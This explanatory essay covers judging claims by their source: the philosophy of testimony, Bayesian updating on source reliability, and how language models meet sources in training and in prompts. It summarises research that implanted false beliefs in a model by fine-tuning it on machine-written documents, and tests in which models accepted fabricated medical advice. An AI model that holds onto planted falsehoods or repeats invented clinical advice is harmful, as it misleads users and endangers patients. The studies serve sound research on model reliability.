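# Judging claims by their source, in people and in language models

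## What is a source, and where does a language model meet one?

People judge a claim by its source when they let who made it, and in what setting, affect how much they believe it. They do this constantly because they can check so little for themselves. Much of what they know about history, science, politics and one another comes from what others have told them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend even more heavily on people's words because they learn mostly from text.

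Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. Most people outside medicine can't tell whether the advice "If you are on warfarin, eat about the same amount of spinach every week" is good pharmacology or family folklore, and reading it more closely won't help much. If a patient who has just started on the drug finds it in a pharmacology textbook, she can reasonably believe it and plan her shopping around it. If her biology teacher says it, she can believe it too, perhaps a little less firmly, since the teacher is probably repeating something read years ago. But she can also ask the teacher why. If she reads it in an anonymous forum post, she has reason to ask a pharmacist about it, but not much more. If a worried daughter says it to her father in a novel, the novelist isn't telling the patient anything about warfarin. The novelist may have looked it up or made it up, and a reader harmed by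 following it would have little reason to complain.

The advice is sound, because spinach contains a lot of vitamin K, which works against the drug. It is equally sound in all four places, but the patient's grounds for believing it differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler pair of cases, in which someone tells you that your favourite team won last night. You are clearly justified in believing this if the speaker is a friend whom you know to be a highly reliable sports reporter. It is much less clear that you are justified if the speaker is a stranger, and philosophers disagree about what more you would need.

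### Testimony, provenance and cues

Philosophers use *testimony* to mean any statement, spoken or written, that someone offers to others as true, whether in court or elsewhere. The belief that a hearer or reader forms by accepting the statement is called a testimonial belief. The textbook, the lesson and the forum post all contain testimony about warfarin. The novel contains it at most inside the story, from daughter to father.

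A claim's *provenance* is where it came from: its author, its publisher, its date and everyone who passed it on. Every claim has a provenance, even if nobody recorded it. *Source metadata* is the part that somebody recorded and kept with the text, such as a byline, a date or a web address. Whoever wrote the forum post about spinach has a definite amount of medical training, but the patient has no record of how much.

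Readers often have to infer the source of a text from cues. A *source cue* is anything in or around a text from which a reader can infer who produced it or how reliable they are. Examples include metadata, spelling, footnotes, doses in milligrams and the words "my cousin is a nurse". *Institutional cues*, such as a degree, a journal's name or a school textbook, are backed by an organisation's checks and sanctions. They usually deserve more weight than a confident tone, because somebody other than the speaker was supposed to check the work and could punish a failure.

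Cues are evidence of where a claim came from, but people can fake them, and wording is among the easiest to fake. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a viewpoint article, uses the term "clinical language shielding" for false health claims dressed in medical terminology, plausible clinical reasoning and invented references. The worry is that readers then judge credibility by the language and never evaluate the content.

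A reader can learn from a source who is speaking, how the claim reached that person, and what kind of speech it is. These vary independently, though they are easy to confuse. A heart specialist may report the results of her own trial or repeat something she heard at lunch. The speaker is the same, but the claims reached her in very different ways. She might also write thrillers, tell jokes, or appear in a paid advertisement for spinach powder. Her competence is the same throughout, but it would be a mistake to treat a line from a thriller as her medical opinion.

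A reader needs to identify the kind of speech first, because she can't weigh a claim's reliability until she knows that somebody is asserting the sentence. She will believe a claim too much or too little if she misjudges the speaker, but she will find a claim where nobody made one if she misjudges the kind of speech. Advertisements are an in-between case, because the advertiser offers the sentence as true but has a reason to do so whether or not it is.

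### How a language model is made and used

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*. A token is a short chunk of text, often a whole word if the word is common and a fragment if it is rare. To write an answer, the system picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model on the result, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

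The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers that fix how strongly the nodes in its network influence one another. Nobody sets these by hand. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model and scores its prediction at each position. The usual penalty is

penalty = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

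where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Say the text so far is "eat about the same amount of spinach every". If the next token is "week" and the model had given it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Had the model given it only 0.1, the penalty would be about 2.3. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a process that covers billions or trillions of examples, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and takes weeks or months.

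That formula doesn't include whether the text is true or who wrote it. If the collection also contains a forum post with the advice "eat no spinach at all", the model lowers its penalty on that post by predicting "no", just as it lowers its penalty on the textbook by predicting the different word used there. A model that has learned how forum posts differ from textbooks will predict both better, so training does encourage learning about sources, but only as far as that helps predict the next token. The model usually has to learn these differences from the text alone, since developers commonly remove the web address before training.

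Developers do some of the judging of sources themselves when they filter the collection before pretraining, removing duplicates and harmful material. If a finished model's answers about pharmacology draw mostly on textbooks, that may be because its developer included many of them, even if the model gives textbooks no more weight than other sources.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of text. Companies use it, together with other methods such as rewarding answers that people prefer, to turn a text-predictor into an assistant. Researchers also use it to study how models learn, because pretraining is far too expensive to repeat for every question. Bengio and colleagues note that developers disclose training data in a limited and inconsistent way, so outsiders often can't tell what a given model has already seen. Researchers can instead fine-tune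 a finished model on a few thousand documents with invented contents and see what it learns. This is an imperfect substitute for pretraining, because the model already holds a great deal of information and may have learned a good deal about sources before it sees the new documents.

After training, people use the model by giving it a *prompt*, which is all the text the model receives at the time of use. It contains the user's question, any instructions from the company that runs the service, and often documents that the system has fetched from the web or a private database. The model's weights ordinarily don't change while it answers.

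### Two places to meet a source

A model can therefore encounter the sentence about spinach in two different ways. In training, the sentence changes the weights very slightly and is then gone. When a patient asks about warfarin a year later, the model has no page to look back at, only weights changed by the textbook, the forum post and a vast number of other texts. In the prompt, the full sentence appears next to the question, along with any byline or web address that came with it, and it doesn't change the weights. A rough human comparison is between something learned at school long ago and a leaflet in one's hand.

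Experiments with prompts are quick and cheap, but they don't necessarily reveal what happens in training. The best evidence for this comes from Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025). In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, they gave a Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same information in a prompt and through fine-tuning. One of their datasets, taken from earlier work, describes fictional celebrities. For some of them, the training text always puts the name before the description, for example by naming Daphne Barrington and then identifying her as the director of a certain film. The test reverses this order by giving the model the description and asking it to pick the right name from four options. The model scored close to the maximum with the entire dataset in the prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning on it.

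A score near zero is odd, since guessing among four names would give about a quarter. This happened because the fine-tuned model always favoured other celebrities whose names had come after a description in training. The model had learned from the documents which names tend to appear in that position, and this outweighed the fact the researchers were testing.

The gap was smaller for simple comparisons between nonsense creatures, though prompting still worked better. When the reversed fact belonged to a larger set of related facts, fine-tuning alone did better than chance. Lampinen and colleagues also closed much of the gap by putting the documents in a model's prompt, having it write out the reversals and other inferences, and adding these to the fine-tuning text. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on how the training text presents a fact.

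Putting examples in the prompt does not always work better than fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two using formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning gave better results on new strings from the language the models had just learned. Fine-tuned models also performed similarly whatever their size or maker, while results from the prompt varied widely between models, so a finding about prompts in one model may not hold for another.

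The routes also differ in how well information stands up to argument. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Meta's Llama 3.3 70B treat false claims as true, for instance that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They either put the claim into the prompt, using the most effective of twenty persuasive versions, or fine-tuned the model on 40,000 machine-written documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Both methods worked well when nobody challenged the claim, and the model would use the wrong temperature when writing software for an oven. But when a second model argued for four turns that the claim was false, the model with the claim in its prompt often gave it up. The fine-tuned model usually maintained the claim and frequently argued back, except over claims as absurd as a different law of gravity.

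This comparison is less clean than the one with the celebrities, because it sets a single prompt against 40,000 documents, and some of the difference may come from quantity. Still, a model that drops a doubtful claim from its prompt after a little questioning may well keep the same claim if it learned it in training, and testing only the prompt would not reveal this.

### Three abilities

Whether language models can judge sources depends on three abilities. The first is *recognising a source*, such as telling whether a passage comes from a textbook, a forum or a novel. A researcher can test this by asking the model. The second is *learning more from a reliable source* during training. To test this, a researcher trains a model on conflicting documents, some from a source with a good record and some from one with a bad record, and later asks about the disputed point with none of the documents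 in the prompt. The third is *acting on reliability when answering*. The simplest test is to put a textbook's advice and a forum's advice in one prompt and see which shapes the answer.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A model might label the forum post correctly every time even though the post had altered its weights just as much as the textbook did. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence for this. Training on machine-written documents still implanted false claims in models that knew about the technique, though a model could know that such documents exist and still be unable to spot one. People sometimes have the same trouble. Someone may remember that a story came from a tabloid and still half believe it. But there is less reason to expect these abilities to occur together in a model, since the penalty in pretraining doesn't directly target any of them.

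The third ability is hard to score on medical advice, for example. The physician Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave language models real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios that doctors wrote. Several models accepted one note's false advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' own institution. The release reports nine models and more than a million prompts, while the University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. False advice in the discharge notes fooled the models more often than false claims in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

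That would be a failure for a patient, but a sensible reader also gives a hospital note more credit than a Reddit thread. The models went wrong because they had too little else to weigh against the note's authority. It's also not certain that the source made the difference, because the false claims in the notes were newly invented, while those from Reddit were common myths that the models may well have seen debunked in training. Separating the two explanations would require putting the same false sentence into both settings, as with the spinach.

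## Must you know who is speaking before you may believe them?

A patient who reads an anonymous forum post about warfarin and spinach knows nothing about who wrote it. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether she may believe it anyway. *Reductionists* hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must ultimately rest on something other than testimony, such as what she has seen, remembered and worked out for herself. *Non-reductionists* hold that she may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason to doubt it.

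### Trust learned from experience

The classic argument for reductionism comes from David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748). Hume argues that nothing about a report itself connects it with the fact it describes. People rely on witnesses only because they have observed that witnesses mostly tell the truth and that the facts usually match the reports. They treat a report as a sign of an event, much as they treat a dark cloud as a sign of rain. Experience has also taught them that this works because most people have fairly good memories, tend to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying.

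If trust comes from experience, it should vary with experience. Hume's hearer counts the cases on each side, and the difference determines how confident she is. A hundred cases against fifty leave her doubtful, while a hundred against one leave her fairly sure. She grows suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, when they are few or of doubtful character, when they stand to gain, and when they hesitate or insist too violently. She can notice several of these things in a stranger, so even Hume doesn't require her to know who is speaking, only to have seen how reports of that kind turn out.

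But most people have checked only a tiny share of what they believe about history or medicine, and they learned even their own date of birth from somebody else. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady pressed this point against Hume in *Testimony* (1992). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why asking other people to check doesn't help. If you need Bill to confirm what Alice said, you need Carly to confirm that Bill is honest, and sooner or later you either come back to Alice or run out of people. Hume's essay has the same problem. He holds that nobody in any age or country has observed a dead man come back to life, but he could have learned that only from other people's reports.

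Coady also argued that testimony couldn't all be unreliable. He imagined Martians whose reports never match the facts, and pointed out that a visitor would have no way to work out what their words meant. If that is right, anyone who understands a language already has some reason to think that its speakers often say true things. But this is a weak reason to believe any particular report, because people are more reliable on some subjects than on others. Your friends, for example, are probably very reliable about which music they like and much less reliable about politics.

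A reductionist can reply that people gather more evidence than Coady allowed, and gather it early. Alvin Goldman points out in *Experts* (2001) that the first reports a child hears are mostly about things in front of her, such as a furry cat or a toy under the piano. She can see the cat and can tell that the speaker sees it too. From many such cases, she might conclude that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman makes this suggestion tentatively, because babies may have to assume that speech is about visible things before they can interpret it at all. Extending the child's conclusion from visible objects to subjects like pharmacology is also a large step.

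The British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker avoids some of these difficulties by asking for less. Under her *local* reductionism, a hearer needs grounds for trusting this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion, but doesn't have to show that people in general are reliable. The hearer gets these grounds partly by monitoring the speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. If a friend tells you that he has a new puppy, you can draw on his past record with such news, which you may have checked by going to his house and seeing for yourself. Fricker exempts young children, who haven't lived long enough to collect such grounds.

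Critics answer that even adults often lack reasons to trust a speaker. Suppose you arrive in a foreign city and ask a stranger where your hotel is, and she says it is three blocks down the road. You seem entitled to start walking, although you know almost nothing about her. Critics also cite psychological evidence that people are poor at spotting false testimony, though other researchers dispute this. If the critics are right, monitoring a speaker gives a hearer much weaker grounds for belief than she supposes.

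Local reductionists reply that the situation gives you reasons to believe even a stranger. She is standing in the street you asked about, she has no obvious motive to mislead you, and the best explanation of her answer may be that the hotel is there. This seems a good reply, but it changes what the view requires. You can have adequate grounds without knowing anything particular about the speaker, as long as you know enough about the circumstances in which people say such things.

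### A default right to believe

Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, thought that our trust in what others say is mostly innate. In 1764 he described a *principle of veracity*, which inclines people to tell the truth, and a matching *principle of credulity*, which inclines them to believe what others tell them. If trust grew out of experience, Reid argued, it would be weakest in small children and strengthen with age. He thought that children instead start by believing nearly everything and learn from experience when to hold back.

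Reid also compared testimony with perception. People believe there is a chair in the room without first proving that their eyesight is reliable, and any such proof would have to use eyesight somewhere. If they may rely on their eyes until something goes wrong, they should be able to rely on each other in the same way. But the comparison is weakened because speakers often have an interest in what their listeners believe, while objects like chairs have none. A tendency to trust could also be natural without being reasonable.

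Tyler Burge tried to supply the missing justification in *Content Preservation* (1993). His Acceptance Principle, which Goldman quotes, gives a person the right to accept whatever someone presents to her as true, if she understands it and has no stronger reason against it. Burge compares conversation to memory. Someone working through a long proof relies on remembering the earlier steps, but she doesn't add "my memory is reliable" as a premise. Memory just keeps the earlier results available, and Burge thinks conversation can do the same between two people. An intelligible message is a sign of a rational mind, and reasoning generally aims at truth, so the hearer has some right to accept the message before she learns anything else about its source.

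Critics say that this permits gullibility, since competent liars are intelligible too. Fricker's example is a claim by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. In an example from the American philosopher Jennifer Lackey, you see aliens drop a notebook that seems to be written in English and to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no particular reason to doubt either claim, but believing it would seem irrational.

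Non-reductionists have a decent answer to the case of the blogger. Most adults know that people post a lot of rubbish online, which gives them a reason for doubt. Some non-reductionists add that a hearer keeps her default right to believe only while she stays alert to such reasons. But nobody has background knowledge about alien notebooks. If it is still unreasonable to believe the notebook, then having no reason for doubt can't be enough to justify belief.

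For ordinary adults, the two camps are therefore closer than their slogans suggest. Goldman asks you to imagine that a passer-by states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether you should believe him depends a great deal on whether he is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old child, and both camps can accommodate this. A non-reductionist will say that the professor's training strengthens your existing right to believe him, and that the child's age cancels that right. When two speakers contradict each other, the default right doesn't settle whom to believe, since you can't have the right to believe both. You then have to look for evidence about the speakers, which reductionists require from the start.

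### Taking someone's word for it

Both camps so far have treated a speaker rather like an instrument that may or may not work. Richard Moran thinks this leaves out what is special about being told something. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), he distinguishes believing the speaker from believing the statement, and argues that a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth. On this *assurance view*, your reason to believe her is that she has taken responsibility, which is a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence.

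The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a fingerprint. If you leave one at an ice cream shop, it is evidence that you were there, even if you left it by accident, but you can't assure somebody of something by accident. The view also explains why a hearer may feel wronged when a friend's confident claim turns out to be baseless, but not when a broken thermometer misleads her just as badly, since only the friend gave her an assurance.

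Lackey replies with an example in which your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open and Evelyn overhears. Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Your friend gave an assurance only to you, yet it is hard to see how your belief could be better supported than hers. Moran can answer that an assurance is a good reason only when the speaker is sincere and has taken proper care over the facts. But those conditions affect how likely the statement is to be true, and Evelyn benefits from them as much as you do. Only you have a right to complain to your friend if the shop is shut. That right matters between friends and may make speakers more careful, but by itself it doesn't make the shop more likely to be open.

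Lackey draws a more general lesson, that hearers can learn from reliable statements even if the speakers don't believe them. In her best-known case, a creationist biology teacher named Stella has read the relevant textbooks but rejects evolution. She nevertheless tells her fourth-grade pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Stella doesn't believe the claim, so she doesn't know it, but Lackey argues that her pupils can come to know it. If so, a speaker can pass on knowledge that she doesn't have.

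Carter and Nickel point out in *On Testimony and Transmission* that somebody further back in the chain still knows the fact, even if Stella doesn't, so her pupils may be getting their knowledge from the biologists behind the textbook. This is a fair objection to the claim that testimony can create knowledge from nothing. It is a weaker objection to the narrower point that the pupils needn't know what Stella privately thinks. Her statement is reliable because she follows a reliable book, so anyone who wants to know why the statement is reliable has to find out where it came from. If Stella began teaching what she believes instead, her lessons would become unreliable even if her manner in class stayed the same.

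Lackey thinks a hearer needs some positive reasons of her own as well as a reliable statement. These reasons can be weaker than Hume or Fricker would want, as long as they keep her trust from being irrational. A reader of the alien notebook lacks such reasons, even if the aliens are scrupulous reporters.

### What can a non-expert check?

All of this is harder when the speaker is an expert and the hearer couldn't follow the evidence even if she saw it. One of John Hardwig's examples in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done all the work alone, so even the physicists had to take much of the result on trust. A layperson is worse off, because she usually lacks some of the expert's premises, can't judge how well they support the conclusion and doesn't know the objections. Hardwig concluded that her trust is necessarily blind, but he still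 thought she could gain knowledge by it and that deferring is often more rational than thinking for herself.

Goldman thinks that Hardwig gives up too early. A novice may lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons of her own for thinking that the expert's are good. His test case is a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't use any opinions of her own on the subject to choose between them. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

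- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the two by other experts, including formal credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman asks about experts whom the novice can identify. Anonymity weakens some of his five sources of evidence much more than others.

Anonymity affects the arguments least, because they are in the text. A novice can rarely assess them directly, but Goldman suggests watching how the dispute goes. If one expert answers every point and the other never answers any, the first probably knows more. A forum thread can show this as well as a public debate, although a single post can't. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also produce them.

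Agreement looks as though it should survive too, because anyone can count posts. Goldman uses a short piece of probability to show why counting can mislead. Suppose that expert X believes a claim H, and the novice then learns that Y believes it as well. Y's agreement multiplies the strength of her evidence by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

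If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities are 1 and the result is 1, so his agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y follows X only 80% of the time, provided that he does so equally often whether H is true or false. His agreement helps only if he would have been more likely to dissent had X been wrong, as he might have been if he had run his own experiment or checked X's reasoning for flaws.

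A reader of ten anonymous posts can seldom tell whether Y is that kind of person, or even whether Y and X are different people. Sometimes the texts contain clues. Ten posts that make the same odd mistake probably have a common origin, while posts that describe different patients in different words may have separate ones. Without such clues, the reader has little idea whether she has ten pieces of evidence or one.

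Credentials depend more directly on identity. An anonymous writer can say she is a nurse, but the reader has to take that on trust too. The reader of an unsigned article in a medical encyclopedia doesn't know the author either, but she knows that the publisher has put its name behind the text, and that may be more useful than knowing who wrote it.

A source's interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who can't find out who paid for a report lacks this evidence, unless the text reveals the interest, for instance by linking to a shop. Biases that a whole field shares are hard for a novice to detect even when she knows who is speaking.

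Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. A novice can use it because some claims that only a specialist could judge at first become easy for anyone to check later. In 2000, for example, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can infer that this person has some special knowledge without acquiring it herself. Repairs and medical treatments offer similar tests, since she can often see whether the machine works again or the patient recovers.

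Language models seem to set their own limits on how far a source's good record extends. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), five of six models counted an informant's record of predicting river levels in favor of the informant's claims about other natural causes, but not claims about spirits.

Readers can use a writer's track record without knowing the writer's legal name, as long as they know that the same source made the earlier claims. A forum member who has posted under one invented name for ten years can build an excellent record, and regular readers may trust her more than a doctor they have never heard of. If somebody copies her posts into a file without that name, readers of the file can't connect the advice to her record.

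### A reader who has only the text

Suppose now that the patient has two anonymous posts with no dates, usernames or web addresses. In one, the writer advises her to eat about the same amount of spinach every week, and in the other, to eat none.

Hume would let the patient believe each post as far as her experience of similar texts supports it. If she has found that posts with doses and careful qualifications are usually accurate, she may lean towards the one that has them. Fricker would want grounds for trusting this particular post on this subject, and would probably advise the patient to suspend judgment and ask a pharmacist. Reid, Coady and Burge would allow her to believe either post if she had met it alone and had no reason for doubt. Here each post is a reason to doubt the other, so that default right doesn't help her choose. It also applies only to what somebody presents as true,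 and without a title or website the patient may not be able to tell whether a paragraph came from a medical leaflet or a novel.

Moran's view gives the patient the least basis for believing the posts. The writers may well have given their word to the forum's readers, but she can't hold them to it, and if the posts reached her in a file of copied text, she is closer to Evelyn than to the person your friend was speaking to. On Lackey's view, she could still learn from the better post if it was in fact reliable and she had some reason to trust it. But she would need cues to tell which post was the reliable one.

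A listener can use some of these cues without taking anyone's word for anything. Lackey explains in *Testimonial knowledge* that knowledge from testimony has to rest on the content of what somebody says, and gives the example of a woman who sings "I have a soprano voice" in a soprano voice. A listener who believes her because of the sound has learned it by hearing, and would have learned it just as well if she had sung different words. Similarly, a reader can infer from a post's vocabulary that its writer has probably worked in a hospital, even if the writer never mentions it. This is ordinary inference from evidence, so reductionists and non-reductionists can both accept it.

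A language model in pretraining is in some ways a more extreme case of this reader. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a text-trained model inherits what testimony leaves behind but has no standing in the exchange itself, unlike a normal hearer, who trusts a speaker under shared norms. If that is right, the assurance view barely applies to pretraining, because nobody in the training text was giving the model their word.

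Hume's standard still makes sense for a model, since a researcher can ask whether the model relies most on the sources that have most often been right. But a model trained only on text would have difficulty meeting that standard. Goldman's child could check what it was told by looking at the cat, whereas the model can check a report only against other reports, except for claims it can work out for itself, such as sums. Coady thought Hume had left everybody in this position.

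## How much should a source's reliability change a belief?

Hume thought people should trust a report to the extent that reports of the same kind have proved true. Probability theory turns this idea into a calculation. If a reader knows how confident she was before a report and how reliable its source is, she can work out how confident to be afterwards.

### The likelihood ratio

The calculation is easiest in *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, and a probability of 0.8 to odds of 4. Bayes' theorem, a basic result of probability theory, gives the probability that a claim is true after a report:

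P(true | report) = P(true) × P(report | true) ÷ P(report)

The vertical bar means "given". Writing "false" in place of "true" gives the probability that the claim is false. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(report) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × (P(report | true) ÷ P(report | false))

The prior odds are the reader's odds before the report, and the posterior odds are her odds after it. The part in parentheses is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A report with a ratio of 1 should not change her odds, because it was equally likely either way. A ratio below 1 should lower her confidence, as when a habitual liar vouches for something.

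A patient on warfarin might start with a probability of 0.5 that people taking the drug should eat about the same amount of spinach every week. She then finds this advice in a textbook that is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions like this one. The textbook had a 0.95 chance of containing the advice if it is sound and a 0.05 chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 19 and her confidence should rise to 0.95. If she finds the advice instead on a forum that is right 60% of the time on such questions, the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.40, or 1.5, and her confidence should rise to 0.60.

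Her confidence matches the source's accuracy only because she started at even odds. If she had started with a probability of 0.1 that the advice was correct, the textbook would have raised that to 0.68 and the forum to 0.14.

A source's overall accuracy is enough to work out how much to change a belief only if the source is equally accurate whether the claim is true or false. If 60% of home remedies work, forum members who endorse every remedy will be right 60% of the time. But they are just as likely to endorse a remedy that doesn't work as one that does, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their endorsement shouldn't change a belief about any remedy.

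### Taking away the label

Suppose somebody copies equal amounts of the textbook and the forum into one file without the labels. Half the reports come from a source that is right 95% of the time and half from one that is right 60% of the time, so the patient should give every report a confidence of 0.775. That is correct for the file as a whole, since 77.5% of the reports will be right, but she will trust the textbook too little and the forum too much.

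The writing style may help her. Suppose that she can use it to identify the source correctly 90% of the time. If a passage looks like the textbook, her confidence should be

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915

and if it looks like a forum post, it should be

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.635

These figures are close to the 0.95 and 0.60 that she would reach with labels. How much accuracy she loses without the label therefore depends on how well the text itself identifies its source. A common measure of inaccuracy is the average squared gap between a reader's confidence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. By this measure, a style cue that is right 90% of the time makes up for 64% of the loss, while one that is right 75% of the time makes up for only 25%.

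The label matters even more when sources disagree. Suppose the patient finds the advice in the textbook and then reads a forum post that contradicts it. With labels, she divides 19 by 1.5 and reaches a confidence of 0.93. Without labels or style cues, the two reports cancel out and her confidence returns to 0.5. If she judges each passage separately by its style and identifies both correctly, she reaches 0.86.

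A style cue is less useful when one source is much rarer than the other. If the file contains nine forum posts for every textbook passage, a passage that looks like the textbook is equally likely to be from the textbook or from a forum post in a formal style. The patient's confidence in it should be only 0.775, even though her cue is still right 90% of the time. A language model trained on web pages without their addresses may be closer to this situation, since casual writing is much more common online than textbooks.

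### Ten posts or one?

Suppose ten forum posts advise the patient to avoid spinach altogether. If ten people reached this view independently, each post multiplies her odds that it is right by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she should reach about 58 to 1 (1.5 to the tenth power), or a probability of 0.98. But if nine of them copied the first post without checking it, her probability should rise only to 0.60, because each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the agreement of Goldman's expert who blindly follows another.

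Counting the copies as independent would also lead her to reject the textbook. If the textbook gives the opposite advice, she should give the forum's view a probability of 0.07, but if she counts ten posts separately, she will give it 0.75. Even eight posts counted this way would outweigh the textbook. Repetition makes this mistake more likely because it tends to make a claim more believable to people and to some language models.

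Real posts are often a mix of copying and independent judgment. If each of the nine later writers copied the first writer half the time, and otherwise judged independently with the forum's usual accuracy, the ten posts together would justify a confidence of about 0.83. But the patient can't work this out without some idea of how often writers copy.

Reports can fail to be independent even if nobody copied anybody. The calculation requires that one report wouldn't help someone who already knew whether the claim was true predict the other. Reports from two forum members who relied on the same mistaken leaflet don't meet this condition.

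### When the reader doesn't know how reliable the source is

So far the patient has known how often each source is right, but she will often have little idea. In *Bayesian Epistemology*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2003) describe a reader who must judge a claim and its source at the same time. In the simplest version, the source is either fully reliable, and so always correct, or it asserts the claim at random, with the same probability *a* whether the claim is true or false.

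Suppose that the patient's family has always told her never to eat spinach with warfarin, so she gives the advice to eat a steady amount a probability of only 0.1. She then finds it in an unsigned leaflet. She thinks the leaflet is as likely to be reliable as not, and *a* is 0.5. Her chance of finding the advice there is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if it is sound, and

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it isn't.

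The likelihood ratio is 3, which takes her odds from 1/9 to 1/3 and her confidence in the advice from 0.1 to 0.25.

Reading the advice should also lower her trust in the leaflet, even though it makes her believe the advice more. A reliable leaflet would contain the advice only if it were sound, so the chance that the leaflet is reliable and contains it is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. The chance that the leaflet is unreliable and contains it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The probability that the leaflet is reliable is therefore 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.17, down from 0.5. In this model, trust falls when the claim's prior probability is below *a* and rises when it is above *a*. If her prior probability for the advice had been 0.9, her trust in the leaflet would have risen to 0.64.

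But improbable claims don't always count against the person who makes them. In *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, the philosopher Lydia McGrew (2025) considers a fair lottery with 100 tickets and a witness who tells the truth 75% of the time. He announces that ticket 1 won. Ticket 1 had only a 1% chance of winning, but so did every other ticket he could have named. His announcement gives no reason to trust him less, and it raises the probability that ticket 1 won from 1% to 75%. A claim is suspicious when it is much less probable than the other things the witness might have reported. In McGrew's example, there is no reason to doubt a man who says he met a neighbour named June walking a collie named Daisy, but there might be if he says Daisy was an elephant.

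If a second, equally truthful witness names ticket 2, the probability that the first told the truth drops to about 0.43, the same as for the second. If the second witness independently names ticket 1, the probability that both told the truth rises above 0.99. Two such witnesses who agree about a coin toss justify a confidence of only 0.90. Agreement is stronger evidence in the lottery because two people who are wrong will rarely pick the same ticket by chance. Bovens and Hartmann call this reasoning "too odd not to be true". It depends on the witnesses being independent, since copying would also explain why they agree on something odd.

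### Do people reason this way?

People who follow the rule should give less weight to impressive evidence when the source might have made it up. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, tested this with 97 school students in South Wales. In one dialogue, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects. He read this in either the journal *Science* or a circular email from a dubious address. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Both the source and the number of experiments affected their ratings, and the larger number made more difference when Dave had read about it in *Science*. In a second study, 120 undergraduates rated their own belief in the effects of an energy drink, and source and content again reinforced each other.

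These results count against a simple theory in which people add a fixed bonus for a good source, but they don't show that people multiply odds, even roughly. Multiplying odds fits several patterns of ratings, because better evidence from a reliable source can produce a larger or smaller change in belief depending on how convincing the argument already is. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, compared people's numerical ratings with a model's predictions more strictly and found them broadly consistent.

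In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked whether people also judge a source by what it claims. In one scenario, participants read about Michael, who was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. They rated his reliability from 0 to 10, learned that he recommended either plenty of fluids or valium for a severe cough, and rated him again. Across all the scenarios, expected claims raised trust by about 0.45 points and unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12. When the researchers repeated the study with a different group, expected claims again raised trust, but unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

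Their last experiment, with 416 people, never mentioned reliability. Some participants read that Michael had recommended valium for a cough and had later said that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. When a speaker's first claim was unexpected, participants believed the second 0.64 points less than when the first was expected. People seem to adjust their trust in a speaker even when no one asks them to.

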